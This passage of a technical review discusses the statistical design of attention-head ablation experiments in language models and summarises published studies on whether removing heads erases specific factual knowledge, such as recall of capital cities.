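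With many draws, a researcher can calculate a p-value directly. If b of R random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set's, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The effect of ablating the important heads should be compared with the effects of ablating individual random sets of heads, not with a confidence interval for their mean. That interval narrows as more random sets are drawn, so even an unremarkable set of heads can fall far outside it.

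### Heads from the same layers

If the selected heads are in layers where any ablation does a lot of damage, ablating them can easily do more damage than ablating random heads from anywhere in the model, even if they matter no more than other heads in those layers. A layer-matched control accounts for this by drawing as many heads from each layer as the selected set contains, excluding the selected heads themselves.

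Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used this kind of control to study how models distinguish the senses of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the model's internal vectors for the ambiguous word with human ratings of how related the two meanings are. In Pythia-14M, they disabled the attention patterns of two heads that attended strongly to the disambiguating word, and then those of two other heads in the same layer. Disabling the first pair removed a larger share of the intact model's performance than disabling the second, by about 21 percentage points on average over training. In Pythia-410M, with six selected heads and six controls, the extra loss was tiny, and there was none in the layer where the model did best.

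Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap more in what they do. If so, the selected heads may contribute even when a comparison with layer-matched control heads gives a null result, because the control heads may do the same job.

The comparison also depends on which heads the random control can include. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, removing heads that respond to the abstract structure of a problem reduced a model's agreement with human answers less than removing random heads did, possibly because the random sets could include heads that respond to the problem's content, and removing those did the most harm. A researcher with several groups of important heads should therefore decide in advance whether the control for one group can include heads from the others.

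### Heads of the same size

Ablating a head that adds a long vector to the residual stream usually does more damage than ablating one that adds a short vector, whatever information the head carries. Ranking methods tend to pick heads with large outputs, so the control heads should have outputs about as large.

A head can be large in several senses, and the result may depend on which one the researcher uses. *Borrowed Geometry*, a 2026 study of Gemma 4 31B, reports that removing head 28 of layer 26 did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly strong activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with output projections of similar size. For factual recall, the most relevant measure is probably the size of what the head adds to the residual stream on the prompts in question, since that depends on both the activations and the output projection.

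Niwa and colleagues used that measure to choose control heads when they ablated the heads most sensitive to the relation. Their facts change over time, and each subject and relation had to have at least two different right answers between 2010 and 2020 that the model knew. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the subject–relation pairs into five groups and set one group aside.
2. On the other four, measure how much each head's attention to the subject changes when the relation changes, and subtract the change when only the year changes.
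3. Select the top 10% of heads, without looking at how they affect the answer.
4. For each selected head, find up to four unselected heads in the same layer whose contributions from the subject are closest in size, and draw one at random. Repeat this to build 20 control sets.
5. On the group set aside, delete what the selected heads read from the subject, and compare the result with the average for the control sets.

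The researchers then repeat this with each of the other groups set aside, an approach called cross-fitting. Every fact is tested once, using heads selected without it. The researchers also test heads that respond mostly to the year, with the same number in each layer. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the right answer was no longer ranked first.

| Model | Relation-sensitive heads | Year-sensitive heads | Random heads of similar size |
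|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 2–5% | 8–12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 2–5% | 8–12% |
| Ministral-8B | 52% | 2–5% | 8–12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% | 2–5% | 8–12% |

(The ranges in the last two columns cover all four models.)

A gap this wide is strong evidence that these heads matter for reasons beyond their size or layer. The comparison is weaker if the selected heads are the largest in their layer, because the closest unselected head may still be much smaller. The study also doesn't test unrelated facts, so it establishes that the model needs these heads for this kind of recall, but not what else it needs them for.

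Another of its results matters for tests that add unrelated facts. Information about the year reaches the answer by two routes, one through the subject's tokens and one directly to the last token. The route through the subject supplied 64–75% of the combined effect for facts about who held a position, and 20–46% for facts about who played for a team. Ablating heads that read from the subject might therefore hurt facts about positions more than facts about teams. The difference would then look semantic even though it came from how the model routes the information.

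### Copying heads in GPT-2 small

Huang's study ranked attention heads, tested the ranking on held-out prompts, ran controls, and then tested whether the loss was specific. It compared two tasks, copying and arithmetic, instead of two sets of facts. Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, removed each of the model's 144 heads in turn, and chose the five whose removal most impaired copying on the first half. The order of the heads was almost the same on the second half (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the selection was not an accident of the prompts used.

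On the second half, removing one of the five selected heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the typical probability of the right word by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 more from the same layers as the selected heads. The average loss was 0.029 for the first 1,000 sets and 0.051 for the same-layer sets, and none of the 2,000 sets produced as large a loss as the selected heads.

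The evidence for specificity was much weaker. Subtracting the loss on arithmetic from the loss on copying left 0.139, which implies that the arithmetic loss was about 0.273, two thirds of the copying loss. For random sets of heads, the same difference averaged 0.011, with 90% of sets between −0.130 and 0.163. The p-value was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to running one larger test, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting it whatever the result. In that test, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274, while the selected heads' effect on copying remained far above both controls.

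DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, gave a different answer:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Loss on copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Loss on copying, heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying loss minus arithmetic loss, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying loss minus arithmetic loss, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
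| p-value for specificity | 0.078 (0.274 in the rerun) | 0.001 |

So removing a set of heads can do far more damage than removing random heads, even when the loss isn't reliably specific. Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues found their universal heads in larger models, so it is plausible that removing them disrupted the model generally.

The design has some limits. Every loss is an average over separate ablations, so the study never measured the effect of ablating all five heads together and would miss heads that compensate for one another. The specificity test used random heads from the whole model, but not random heads from the same layers as those five. Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task for a model that can't do arithmetic, because the model has no arithmetic skill to lose.

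### Ordinary text and deliberate damage

Measuring the model's prediction loss on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, takes little compute and checks for general damage. If this loss rises sharply after ablation, the model has lost more than facts about landmarks.

A small rise in perplexity is only weak evidence that the loss is specific, because predicting most words in an article depends more on grammar and context than on stored facts. Suppose one token in fifty depends on recalling a fact, and an ablation lowers the log-probability of every such token by 2.0. The average loss rises by only 0.04, and perplexity by about 4%, even though the model has become much worse at recalling every kind of fact. Ordinary text is therefore useful for checking whether the model is broken, but we need to test it on the unrelated facts to find out whether it has lost factual knowledge in general.

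Kadir and Sonntag added a control that would also suit factual recall. They chose heads likely to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads, and tested them in the same way as the selected heads. In each case, they blocked the heads from attending to the image and compared how far the right answer's probability fell when the image was relevant and when it wasn't. The best selected sets scored about 0.12 and the damaging sets at most 0.025, so it is hard to argue that the selected sets scored well just by being disruptive.

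The comparison also needs a control task on which the model's performance can drop. With an irrelevant image, performance was already near zero, so the subtraction removed very little. Kadir and Sonntag therefore repeated the test with a control question that the model could answer from text alone. Blocking the damaging sets' attention to text lowered performance on that question by 0.23 to 0.78, so this control can detect damage. The best selected set still scored 0.112, while the damaging sets scored between 0.002 and 0.010.

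### Removing more and more heads

A contrast at a single k, the number of heads ablated, could be due to a lucky choice of k. A better test plots the losses for k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on, with many random sets of heads at each k. If the heads are specific, performance on the related facts should fall early while performance on the unrelated ones stays nearly level. At large k, performance on both reaches the floor and the contrast shrinks, but this is not evidence about whether the first few heads are specific. Five random sets at each k, as in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, are enough to show the overall shape but too few for a p-value at any one k.

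The curves also let the researcher avoid the problem of scale by comparing selected and random heads at the same loss on related facts, instead of at the same k. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that removing five selected heads lowers the average on related facts from 0.90 to 0.50 and leaves the average on unrelated facts at 0.86. Lowering the related average to 0.50 with random heads takes sixty of them, and removing those leaves the unrelated average at 0.55. For the same harm to the related facts, removing the selected heads does far less harm to the unrelated ones. Rescaling these averages can't reverse that result if it preserves their order, because 0.86 will still rank above 0.55.

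### What to resample

To put a confidence interval around the contrast, researchers usually resample their data thousands of times and recalculate it each time, a method called the bootstrap. Resampling individual prompts makes the interval too narrow. Ten wordings of "The Colosseum is in" are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a model that loses the fact will probably fail on most of them. If m prompts share a subject and their losses have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is

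n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 landmarks, ten prompts for each and a correlation of 0.8, the 200 prompts are worth about 24.

The solution is to resample whole subjects, keeping all the prompts about each one together. Niwa and colleagues did this with subject–relation pairs, drawing 2,000 samples. For a general claim about relations, such as "heads specialise by relation", the researcher has to resample relations, and three relations are too few to support much of a conclusion, however many prompts the experiment has.

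None of this accounts for uncertainty about which heads the ranking selects. Huang's confidence intervals, for example, treat the five heads as fixed and come from a single split of the data. Repeating the selection on different splits, as in cross-fitting, at least shows whether the result depends on the heads that one split happened to select.

### Many tests at once

A researcher who tries five groups of related facts and four values of k has 20 chances to find a significant contrast. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

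The Holm correction deals with this by testing the smallest of m p-values against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With 20 random draws, the earlier formula can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag had 12 settings, so the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0042, and no result based on 20 draws could have passed. They used 250 draws for the two most promising settings, which allows a p-value as low as 0.004. Both settings passed, with a corrected p-value of 0.048.

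Screening hundreds of heads for candidates calls for a less strict criterion. Rivière and Trott limited the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. This is reasonable for choosing candidates, as long as the final contrast is measured on facts not used in the screening.

### Showing that unrelated facts are unharmed

To show that a loss is specific, an experiment must find that ablation impaired the model's recall of related facts but not of unrelated ones. The second part is harder to establish. Suppose the corrected loss on unrelated facts is 0.15 in log-probability, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.35. The loss is not significant, but the data are compatible with a 30% cut in the typical probability of the right answer. A small or noisy set of unrelated facts will nearly always give a non-significant loss, so a weaker experiment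 makes the ablation look more specific.

Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same objection to experiments in which one condition seems to have no effect. A p-value can't measure the evidence *for* no effect, and a significance test is especially weak when performance is near the ceiling or at chance. They suggest Bayesian methods, which can measure the evidence for and against an effect of zero.

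Another option is an equivalence test. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest loss that would be too small to matter, say 0.10, which is a cut of just under 10% in the typical probability. The facts count as unharmed only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) A loss of 0.03 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08 passes. The earlier loss of 0.15 fails, which leaves open whether the facts were harmed. A loss can also be statistically significant but negligible, such as 0.04 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07.

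Real data show how much depends on the margin. Niwa and colleagues tested whether weakening the route through the subject makes the direct route contribute more. The 95% intervals for the change all included zero:

| Model | Change in the direct route's contribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.015 | −0.031 to 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.045 | −0.103 to 0.003 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.010 | −0.012 to 0.033 |
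| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.004 | −0.052 to 0.092 |

With a margin of 0.05, the Llama and Ministral results would support "no change" and the other two would be inconclusive. All four are non-significant by the usual test.

The researcher also has to test whether the loss on related facts differs from the loss on unrelated ones, because the two may not differ significantly even when only the first is significant. A non-significant difference doesn't mean there is no difference, so Huang's p-value of 0.274 doesn't show that the five heads are equally important for copying and arithmetic.

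An average can also hide damage to a few facts. If five out of 100 unrelated facts each lose 2.0 and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 0.10. Checking the worst-hit facts individually may reveal an overlooked similarity to the targets.

### Reading the results

The table assumes held-out facts and many random draws.

| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Related facts fall sharply, unrelated facts pass an equivalence test, and matched heads do little | The loss is specific to something that the related facts share |
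| Related and unrelated facts both fall sharply, while ordinary text barely changes | The heads help with factual recall in general |
| Both sets of facts and ordinary text get much worse | General damage, perhaps from a universal head |
| Related facts fall more than unrelated ones, but random heads produce the same gap | The related facts are more fragile |
| The contrast beats random heads but not heads of the same layer and size | Layer or size may explain the effect, or the matched heads do the same job |
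| The contrast is positive in probability and near zero in log-odds | Unequal baselines may explain the effect |
| Related facts fall sharply, and unrelated facts show a non-significant loss with a wide interval | Undecided until there are more unrelated facts |
| The target facts used in the ranking fall, but held-out target facts and related facts don't | The ranking fitted the particular facts used to select the heads |
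| Only one value of k gives a contrast | Probably chance, unless it recurs on new facts |
| Nothing falls much | The ranking missed the important heads, or other components made up for their loss |

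## What published ablations found about specific knowledge

The clearest published result about factual knowledge concerns capital cities. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) switched off 75 attention heads in Pythia 12B. The share of capitals that the model named correctly fell from 97% to zero, but its accuracy on other tasks did not fall. Some of the study's other results are much weaker, and the evidence for narrower knowledge, such as one city or one fact, is even weaker.

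### Scoring a head from its weights

Elhelo and Geva ranked the heads without running the model. Their method, MAPS, treats each head as a table of links between words. Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, U the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and W_VO the product of the head's value matrix and its slice of the output projection. The table is

M = E · W_VO · U

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" shows how much the head would add to each token's logit if it attended only to "France". If "Paris" has one of the highest values in that row, the head links France to its capital.

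To score a head for a relation R, the researchers take a list D_R of correct pairs (s, t), such as France and Paris, and count how often the head makes the right link:

φ_R = (1/|D_R|) · Σ_(s,t) 1[t is among the k highest values in row s]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For most relations, k is 10 in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary contains more versions of the same word. A head that ranks the right capital high enough for 24 of 32 countries scores 0.75.

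A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones almost never reach that score. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices reached it, compared with 250 trained heads, and in the other five models no random matrices did.

MAPS can find redundant heads that removing heads one at a time misses. Heads A and B from the earlier example would both score highly, even if B were a dormant backup. However, the score ignores where a head attends, so a head could score highly for linking every country to its capital in M yet never attend to a country in practice. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the scores with the heads' outputs on real prompts. For capitals, the correlation across heads was 0.89 in Pythia 12B and 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B. For products and their makers, it was only 0.49 in the Llama model.

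### Losing the capitals

The ablation test used prompts such as "The capital of France is". Elhelo and Geva zeroed the highest-scoring heads at the last token, up to 150 heads (250 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama). They left out heads with a score of zero and stopped early if accuracy reached zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads at random, in five separate draws. They also measured accuracy on up to five control tasks, each testing a different relation.

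| Country to capital | Heads removed | Intact model | Without selected heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.72 (1) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 (1) |
| Pythia 12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 (2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87 → 0.87 (5) |
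| Llama-3.1-70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.94 (5) |

General damage can't easily explain these numbers, because the selected heads are a small share of each model (about 3% in GPT-2 XL and under 2% in Llama-3.1-8B) and ablating random heads had almost no effect. The pattern also held across three model families.

Still, these ablations removed dozens of heads, whereas Bair and colleagues needed to remove only five for mathematics, and removing the first alone lowered the score by 28.1 points. In Pythia 12B, only 31 heads link at least 15% of the countries to their capitals, so 44 of the 75 removed heads fall below that threshold. Elhelo and Geva found the same spread for other relations, with many heads implementing a relation to different degrees and no small group standing apart from the rest.

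### Where the same method worked less well

Other relations gave mixed results.

| Relation and model | Heads removed | Target task, before and after | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to language, Pythia 12B | 94 | 1.00 → 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.89 (2) |
| Adjective to comparative, Pythia 12B | 150 | 0.91 → 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 (3) |
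| Object to broader class, GPT-2 XL | 99 | 0.71 → 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.41 (1) |
| Country to language, Llama-3.1-70B | 133 | 0.96 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.92 (4) |
| Product to maker, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.69 (1) |
| Noun to pronoun, Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 (5) |

Removing the heads for comparatives also badly hurt performance on the control tasks. One possible reason is the format of the prompt, which was "lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier;" followed by a new adjective and another arrow. Several other relations used the same arrows, so some of the 150 heads may help the model continue any such pattern. Removing so many heads can also be harmful in itself. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 124 random heads cut accuracy on comparatives from 0.52 to 0.25.

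In the pronoun test, by contrast, the model lost nothing. Its prompt contained five worked examples that together used "she", "he", "they" and "it", so the model may have been able to pick the right pronoun from the prompt without needing heads that link nouns to pronouns.

For products and their makers, the ranking may have failed to find heads that implement the relation. No head in Llama-3.1-8B scored above 0.18 on it, whereas the best head for capitals in Pythia 12B scored 0.97. Removing 12 heads that barely implement a relation should not do much. This explanation doesn't work as well for languages in Llama-3.1-70B, where the best head scored 0.67 and removing 133 heads still left accuracy at 0.90. That model must be able to get the answer some other way, whether through heads that MAPS misses, feed-forward layers or self-repair.

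### How the control tasks were biased towards a specific result

Elhelo and Geva used a control task only if its baseline accuracy was within 20 percentage points of the target task's and fewer than 15% of the heads for the target relation were also heads for the control relation.

This second rule makes the damage more likely to look specific, because it excludes from the controls the relations that the ablation would probably damage most. If the heads for capitals also served official languages, the rule would exclude official languages, even though worse performance on that task would be the best evidence that the heads aren't specific to capitals. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, seven of the 20 tests had no control task, including both tests of official languages. The rule is reasonable for checking whether MAPS identifies what a head does, since the score predicts little damage to the controls,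 but it is much less suitable for measuring how far the damage spreads.

The published tables also give no accuracy for the control tasks after random ablation, so one of the four losses in the specificity contrast is missing. This hardly matters for capitals in Pythia 12B, where the corrected loss on the target task is 0.95 and accuracy on the control tasks did not fall. It matters more for comparatives, where the corrected loss on the target task is 0.71 − 0.09 = 0.62 and accuracy on the control tasks fell by 0.29. If ablating random heads also lowered accuracy on the control tasks by 0.09, the contrast is 0.62 − (0.29 − 0.09) = 0.42. That is still large, but it means the heads matter more for comparatives than for the control tasks, and clearly not only for comparatives.

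In the Pythia models, the same 32 countries were used to score and rank the heads and to build the test prompts, so there were no held-out capitals. Countries whose names take several tokens played no part in the scores, but for 30 of them in Pythia 12B, the scores predicted the heads' outputs as well as they did for the original countries (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.85). This correlation offers some reassurance, though Elhelo and Geva did not repeat the ablation on those countries.

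Many heads serve more than one purpose. The 20 relations fall into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying a name. Of the heads that implement or suppress at least one relation, these shares do so in two or more categories:

| Model | Heads in more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | 11% |

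A head that links countries to both their capitals and their languages counts as serving one category here, so the figures understate how much different kinds of fact share heads. Sharing seems to decline as models grow, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama is an exception, with as little sharing as the model almost nine times its size. Elhelo and Geva suggest that its grouped-query attention may be the reason. Another possible reason is that MAPS finds fewer functions in Llama models overall, and therefore fewer per head. Only five heads in the 8-billion-parameter model passed the threshold for capitals, compared with 60 in GPT-2 XL.

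### Knowledge circuits

Around 2024, researchers often looked for knowledge in circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connected components that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task, such as completing a sentence about a capital. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described "capital heads", which produce a country's capital. Using MAPS, Elhelo and Geva identified the heads from that circuit and 46 more in the same model with similar functions, either copying names or linking countries to capitals.

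So a circuit can explain well how a model does a task without including every component a researcher would have to remove to stop the model from doing it. Its components are enough to produce the behaviour on one set of prompts. Other heads with the same function may contribute nothing on those prompts, or too little for the search to keep them, so they remain in place when a researcher ablates the circuit. This may be one reason it took 19 to 118 heads to damage recall of capitals.

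### Five heads for San Francisco

A concept such as San Francisco is narrower than a relation, and there is no list of word pairs to define it. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent each concept as a vector v and look for heads whose outputs point in the same direction:

score(h) = (1/|D|) · Σ_(p in D) cos(o_h(p), v)

D is a set of about 100 prompts that involve the concept, and o_h(p) is the head's output on prompt p. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning. In Gemma-2-2B-it, a Google model with 208 heads, Su and colleagues tested the features for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and French as the language of the conversation. For each one, five heads scored well above the others, so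 they selected those five.

They then multiplied the five heads' outputs by −1. This is a stronger intervention than ablation. Multiplying an output by s changes the residual stream by

(s − 1) · o_h

which is −o_h when s is 0 and −2·o_h when s is −1. The first removes the head's contribution. The second replaces it with an equally strong push in the opposite direction, which the intact model never produces on that prompt. If the model then fails to mention San Francisco, the reason may be that the heads are actively lowering the score of the name, and this would be compatible with the model still being able to produce it without them.

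When asked for five cities in California, the intact model listed Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego, Sacramento and San Jose. After the intervention, it listed New York City, London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. It dropped San Francisco, but also three other Californian cities, and replaced them with cities outside the state. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's feature covers more than San Francisco. That is plausible, but doubling the intervention's strength might have the same effect even if the feature covered only San Francisco.

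The published evidence for San Francisco consists of sample outputs, which illustrate the result but don't measure it. A proper test would compare the effect on facts about San Francisco with the effect on facts about Los Angeles and Boston, and also flip the sign of five random heads with outputs of similar size.

Su and colleagues measured the effect on 3,188 questions in French, where the share of answers in French dropped from 85.35% to 1.66%. This is a strong effect for five heads, but it concerns the choice of language, and a model that answers a French question in English may have lost no knowledge. In an image classifier, they also reduced accuracy on a chosen label to 0%. The concept vector there was the label's row in the output matrix, so the method selected heads because they raised that label's score.

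### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A different kind of specificity separates facts that a model has learned from facts that it reads in its prompt. The heads that Gema and colleagues ranked by their logit contributions were essential for answering questions about a sentence hidden in a long text. To find out whether the same heads also matter for stored knowledge, they ablated them and gave six models three tests that required no text:

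- which country a city belongs to;
- 100 questions about popular topics from PopQA, a set of factual questions, such as who the mother of Jesus was;
- sums and subtractions with two numbers.

They combined the results in a dissociation score. With R for performance on the long texts, P for the average accuracy on the three tests, and k for the number of ablated heads,

DS(k) = (R(0) − R(k)) / R(0) − (P(0) − P(k)) / P(0)

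A score of 1 means the ablation destroyed retrieval from the text and left everything else intact. In all six models (8 to 32 billion parameters), this ranking peaked higher than the rankings it was compared with. Gema and colleagues report that accuracy on the three tests stayed near baseline.

The heads matter for more than one kind of text. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 also lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires following an object through a story. Removing random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 on either. In five of the six models, removing the selected heads also made the models worse at the simpler task of copying an answer word for word from a text.

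The evidence that stored facts survive is weaker, mainly because of how the ablation worked. Gema and colleagues kept each head's value and output matrices but replaced its query with an average one, so the head spread its attention roughly evenly over the prompt. A relevant 12-token sentence in a 3,000-token text then gets about 0.4% of the attention, while the name of the city in a ten-token question still gets about 10%. The ablation therefore blocks far more information in the long texts than in the short questions, regardless of what the heads normally do. Zeroing the heads' outputs in both settings would remove this difference.

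The averaging can also hide a loss. If accuracy on cities fell by 30 points and the other two tests didn't change, P would fall by only 10 points. And the facts were easy ones, which makes accuracy an insensitive measure. (The experiment also runs in one direction only. Removing the heads for stored facts and testing retrieval from text would be needed for a double dissociation.)

### Heads that depend on the kind of answer

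Some heads contribute more to one kind of answer than to another, according to two attempts to reproduce a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. The original study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by copying the falsehood or by recalling that the answer is Apple. Ortu and colleagues found that a handful of heads strongly influenced which answer the model gave.

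*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted these prompts by type of subject and type of answer, and calculated how much each head favoured the false word over the true one. In GPT-2 small, changing the type of answer altered the heads' contributions far more than changing the type of subject, although each comparison used only 124 prompts. Each of the most influential heads favoured the same word, true or false, for every type of answer, and only the strength of the effect varied.

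The heads of Pythia 6.9B varied much more. Head 18 of layer 20 mattered for locations and languages, and head 7 of layer 21 for organisations. Head 5 of layer 24 favoured the falsehood when the answer was a location and the truth when it was a language. Its average over all prompts was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so it would look unimportant in a ranking based on a mixed set of facts. This is a good reason to rank heads on one relation at a time.

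The heads that had seemed to favour the truth may have little to do with stored facts. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the falsehoods in the prompts with true statements and strengthened these heads, GPT-2 gave the right answer less often. Its accuracy fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads apparently suppress copying whether the statement is true or false, so the domain seems to affect how strongly a head suppresses a word in the prompt. The researchers inferred this effect from the heads' logit contributions and did not modify heads separately for each domain, so it is still unclear whether ablating head 7 of layer 21 would impair only answers about organisations.

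In the second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues did examine the intervention by domain. They sorted the GPT-2 prompts into 26 topics and found that vehicles and computers made up more than half of the data. Changing the selected heads' attention had little effect in topics with few prompts. A ranking of heads can therefore reflect the bias of its dataset and be mistaken for a finding about facts in general.

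The two studies disagree about whether heads specialise more in larger models. Campregher and colleagues suggest that they do, since Pythia 6.9B showed more variation between domains than GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialisation in Llama-3.1-8B, where a single head strongly favoured the copied word and support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Comparing one model from each of three families cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training data. The weak MAPS results in Llama models agree with Dotsinski and colleagues' finding, but they may also have other causes.

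Dotsinski and colleagues also checked whether the models knew the facts. GPT-2 ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts in the original dataset when the falsehood was absent. For Pythia 6.9B the figure was 9,137. Nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts therefore could not show copying competing with successful recall.

### Heads that change roles during training

All these experiments study a model at one moment. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed 160 facts from ten relations through the training of OLMo-7B, a model whose developers released its intermediate versions. They compared 40 of those versions with the finished model. For each predicted token, they traced the information backwards from the output and kept every component whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then gave the heads roles:

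- general heads contribute to tokens throughout the sentences;
- entity heads contribute mainly to the subject and the answer;
- relation-answer heads contribute to the answers of at least one relation;
- fact-answer heads contribute to the answer of a particular fact, but to too few others for any of the broader roles.

| Role | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
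| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

At the end, nearly 60% of the model's 1,024 heads still had no role in these facts. General heads came first, and specialised ones followed as the model got better at recall. The general heads were also the most stable, while the fact-answer heads changed constantly. Of all the heads that had this last role in either the finished model or the latest of the earlier versions, only about a fifth had it in both. (That earlier version had seen less than a third of the training text, so there was plenty of time for change.)

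The 99 fact-answer heads are doubtful evidence that some heads hold individual facts, because of how the roles are defined. A head gets the relation-answer role if it contributes, on average, to more than 10% of a relation's answers. A typical relation in the dataset has 17 facts, so if every answer is one token, a head that contributes to one answer averages 0.06 and a head that contributes to two averages 0.12. A fact-answer head is therefore usually one that passed the threshold for exactly one fact in the sample, and a small change in a single contribution is enough to add or remove the label. Some of the turnover may be noise of this kind. Hakimi and colleagues traced information without ablating the heads, so the roles show where contributions came from but not what the model would lose without those heads.

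The set of important heads may change less after pretraining than during it. Su and colleagues found that the heads for their four concepts stayed in the same places when Google turned the base Gemma model into a chat model. A list of important heads may therefore carry over from a base model to its chat version, but we should not expect it to hold for an earlier stage of pretraining.

### From relations down to single facts

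The evidence is strongest for relations. Removing the right heads can abolish recall of capitals in several models, while removing random heads has almost no effect. Two other experiments that ranked heads differently support the general idea. Chughtai and colleagues studied relation heads for countries, and Niwa and colleagues studied heads for facts that change over time. These studies lack a graded set of comparison facts. None of them shows whether a model that can no longer name a country's capital can still name its currency or largest city, so it is hard to say whether the heads help recall facts about capitals, cities or countries.

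For concepts, published ablations report good quantitative results for the choice of French but only sample outputs for San Francisco. Neither result shows a measured loss of knowledge about one entity that leaves knowledge of similar entities intact.

Published ablations give the least support for a loss limited to a single fact. Bayazit and colleagues came closest with weight masks, but they removed groups of facts and did not switch off whole heads. An experiment on one fact also has only one subject, so it provides little independent evidence. Removing whole heads probably also limits how specific the loss can be. The best head for capitals in Pythia 12B links 97% of the countries to the right capital, so removing it can hardly erase Paris and leave Cairo, Sofia and Santiago untouched. Heads that link only a few countries to their capitals are better candidates. MAPS can find them, but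 Elhelo and Geva removed them together with all the others.

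## Whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach

Suppose that a model without its selected heads can no longer complete "The capital of France is", while its recall of unrelated facts is unharmed. The wrong answer still has three possible explanations:

- The association between France and Paris is gone from what is left of the model.
- The association is still there, but the step that reads it out is broken.
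- The model no longer processes the question properly, for instance because the last token doesn't receive the information that the prompt asks for a capital.

The wrong answers are a first clue. If the model now says "Lyon" instead of "Paris", it is still producing French cities. If it says "a" or repeats the prompt, it has probably stopped processing the question.

### Why heads are more likely to affect the read-out

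If early feed-forward layers supply much of what a model recalls about France and later attention heads extract the answer, ablating those heads leaves most of that information intact.

A strict definition of removal shows how much would have to go. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after an attempt to remove a fact, and Y for the right answer. The fact is gone only if

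I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after a complete removal should not be predictably different. Ablating a few heads is unlikely to meet this standard, since every feed-forward layer stays as it was.

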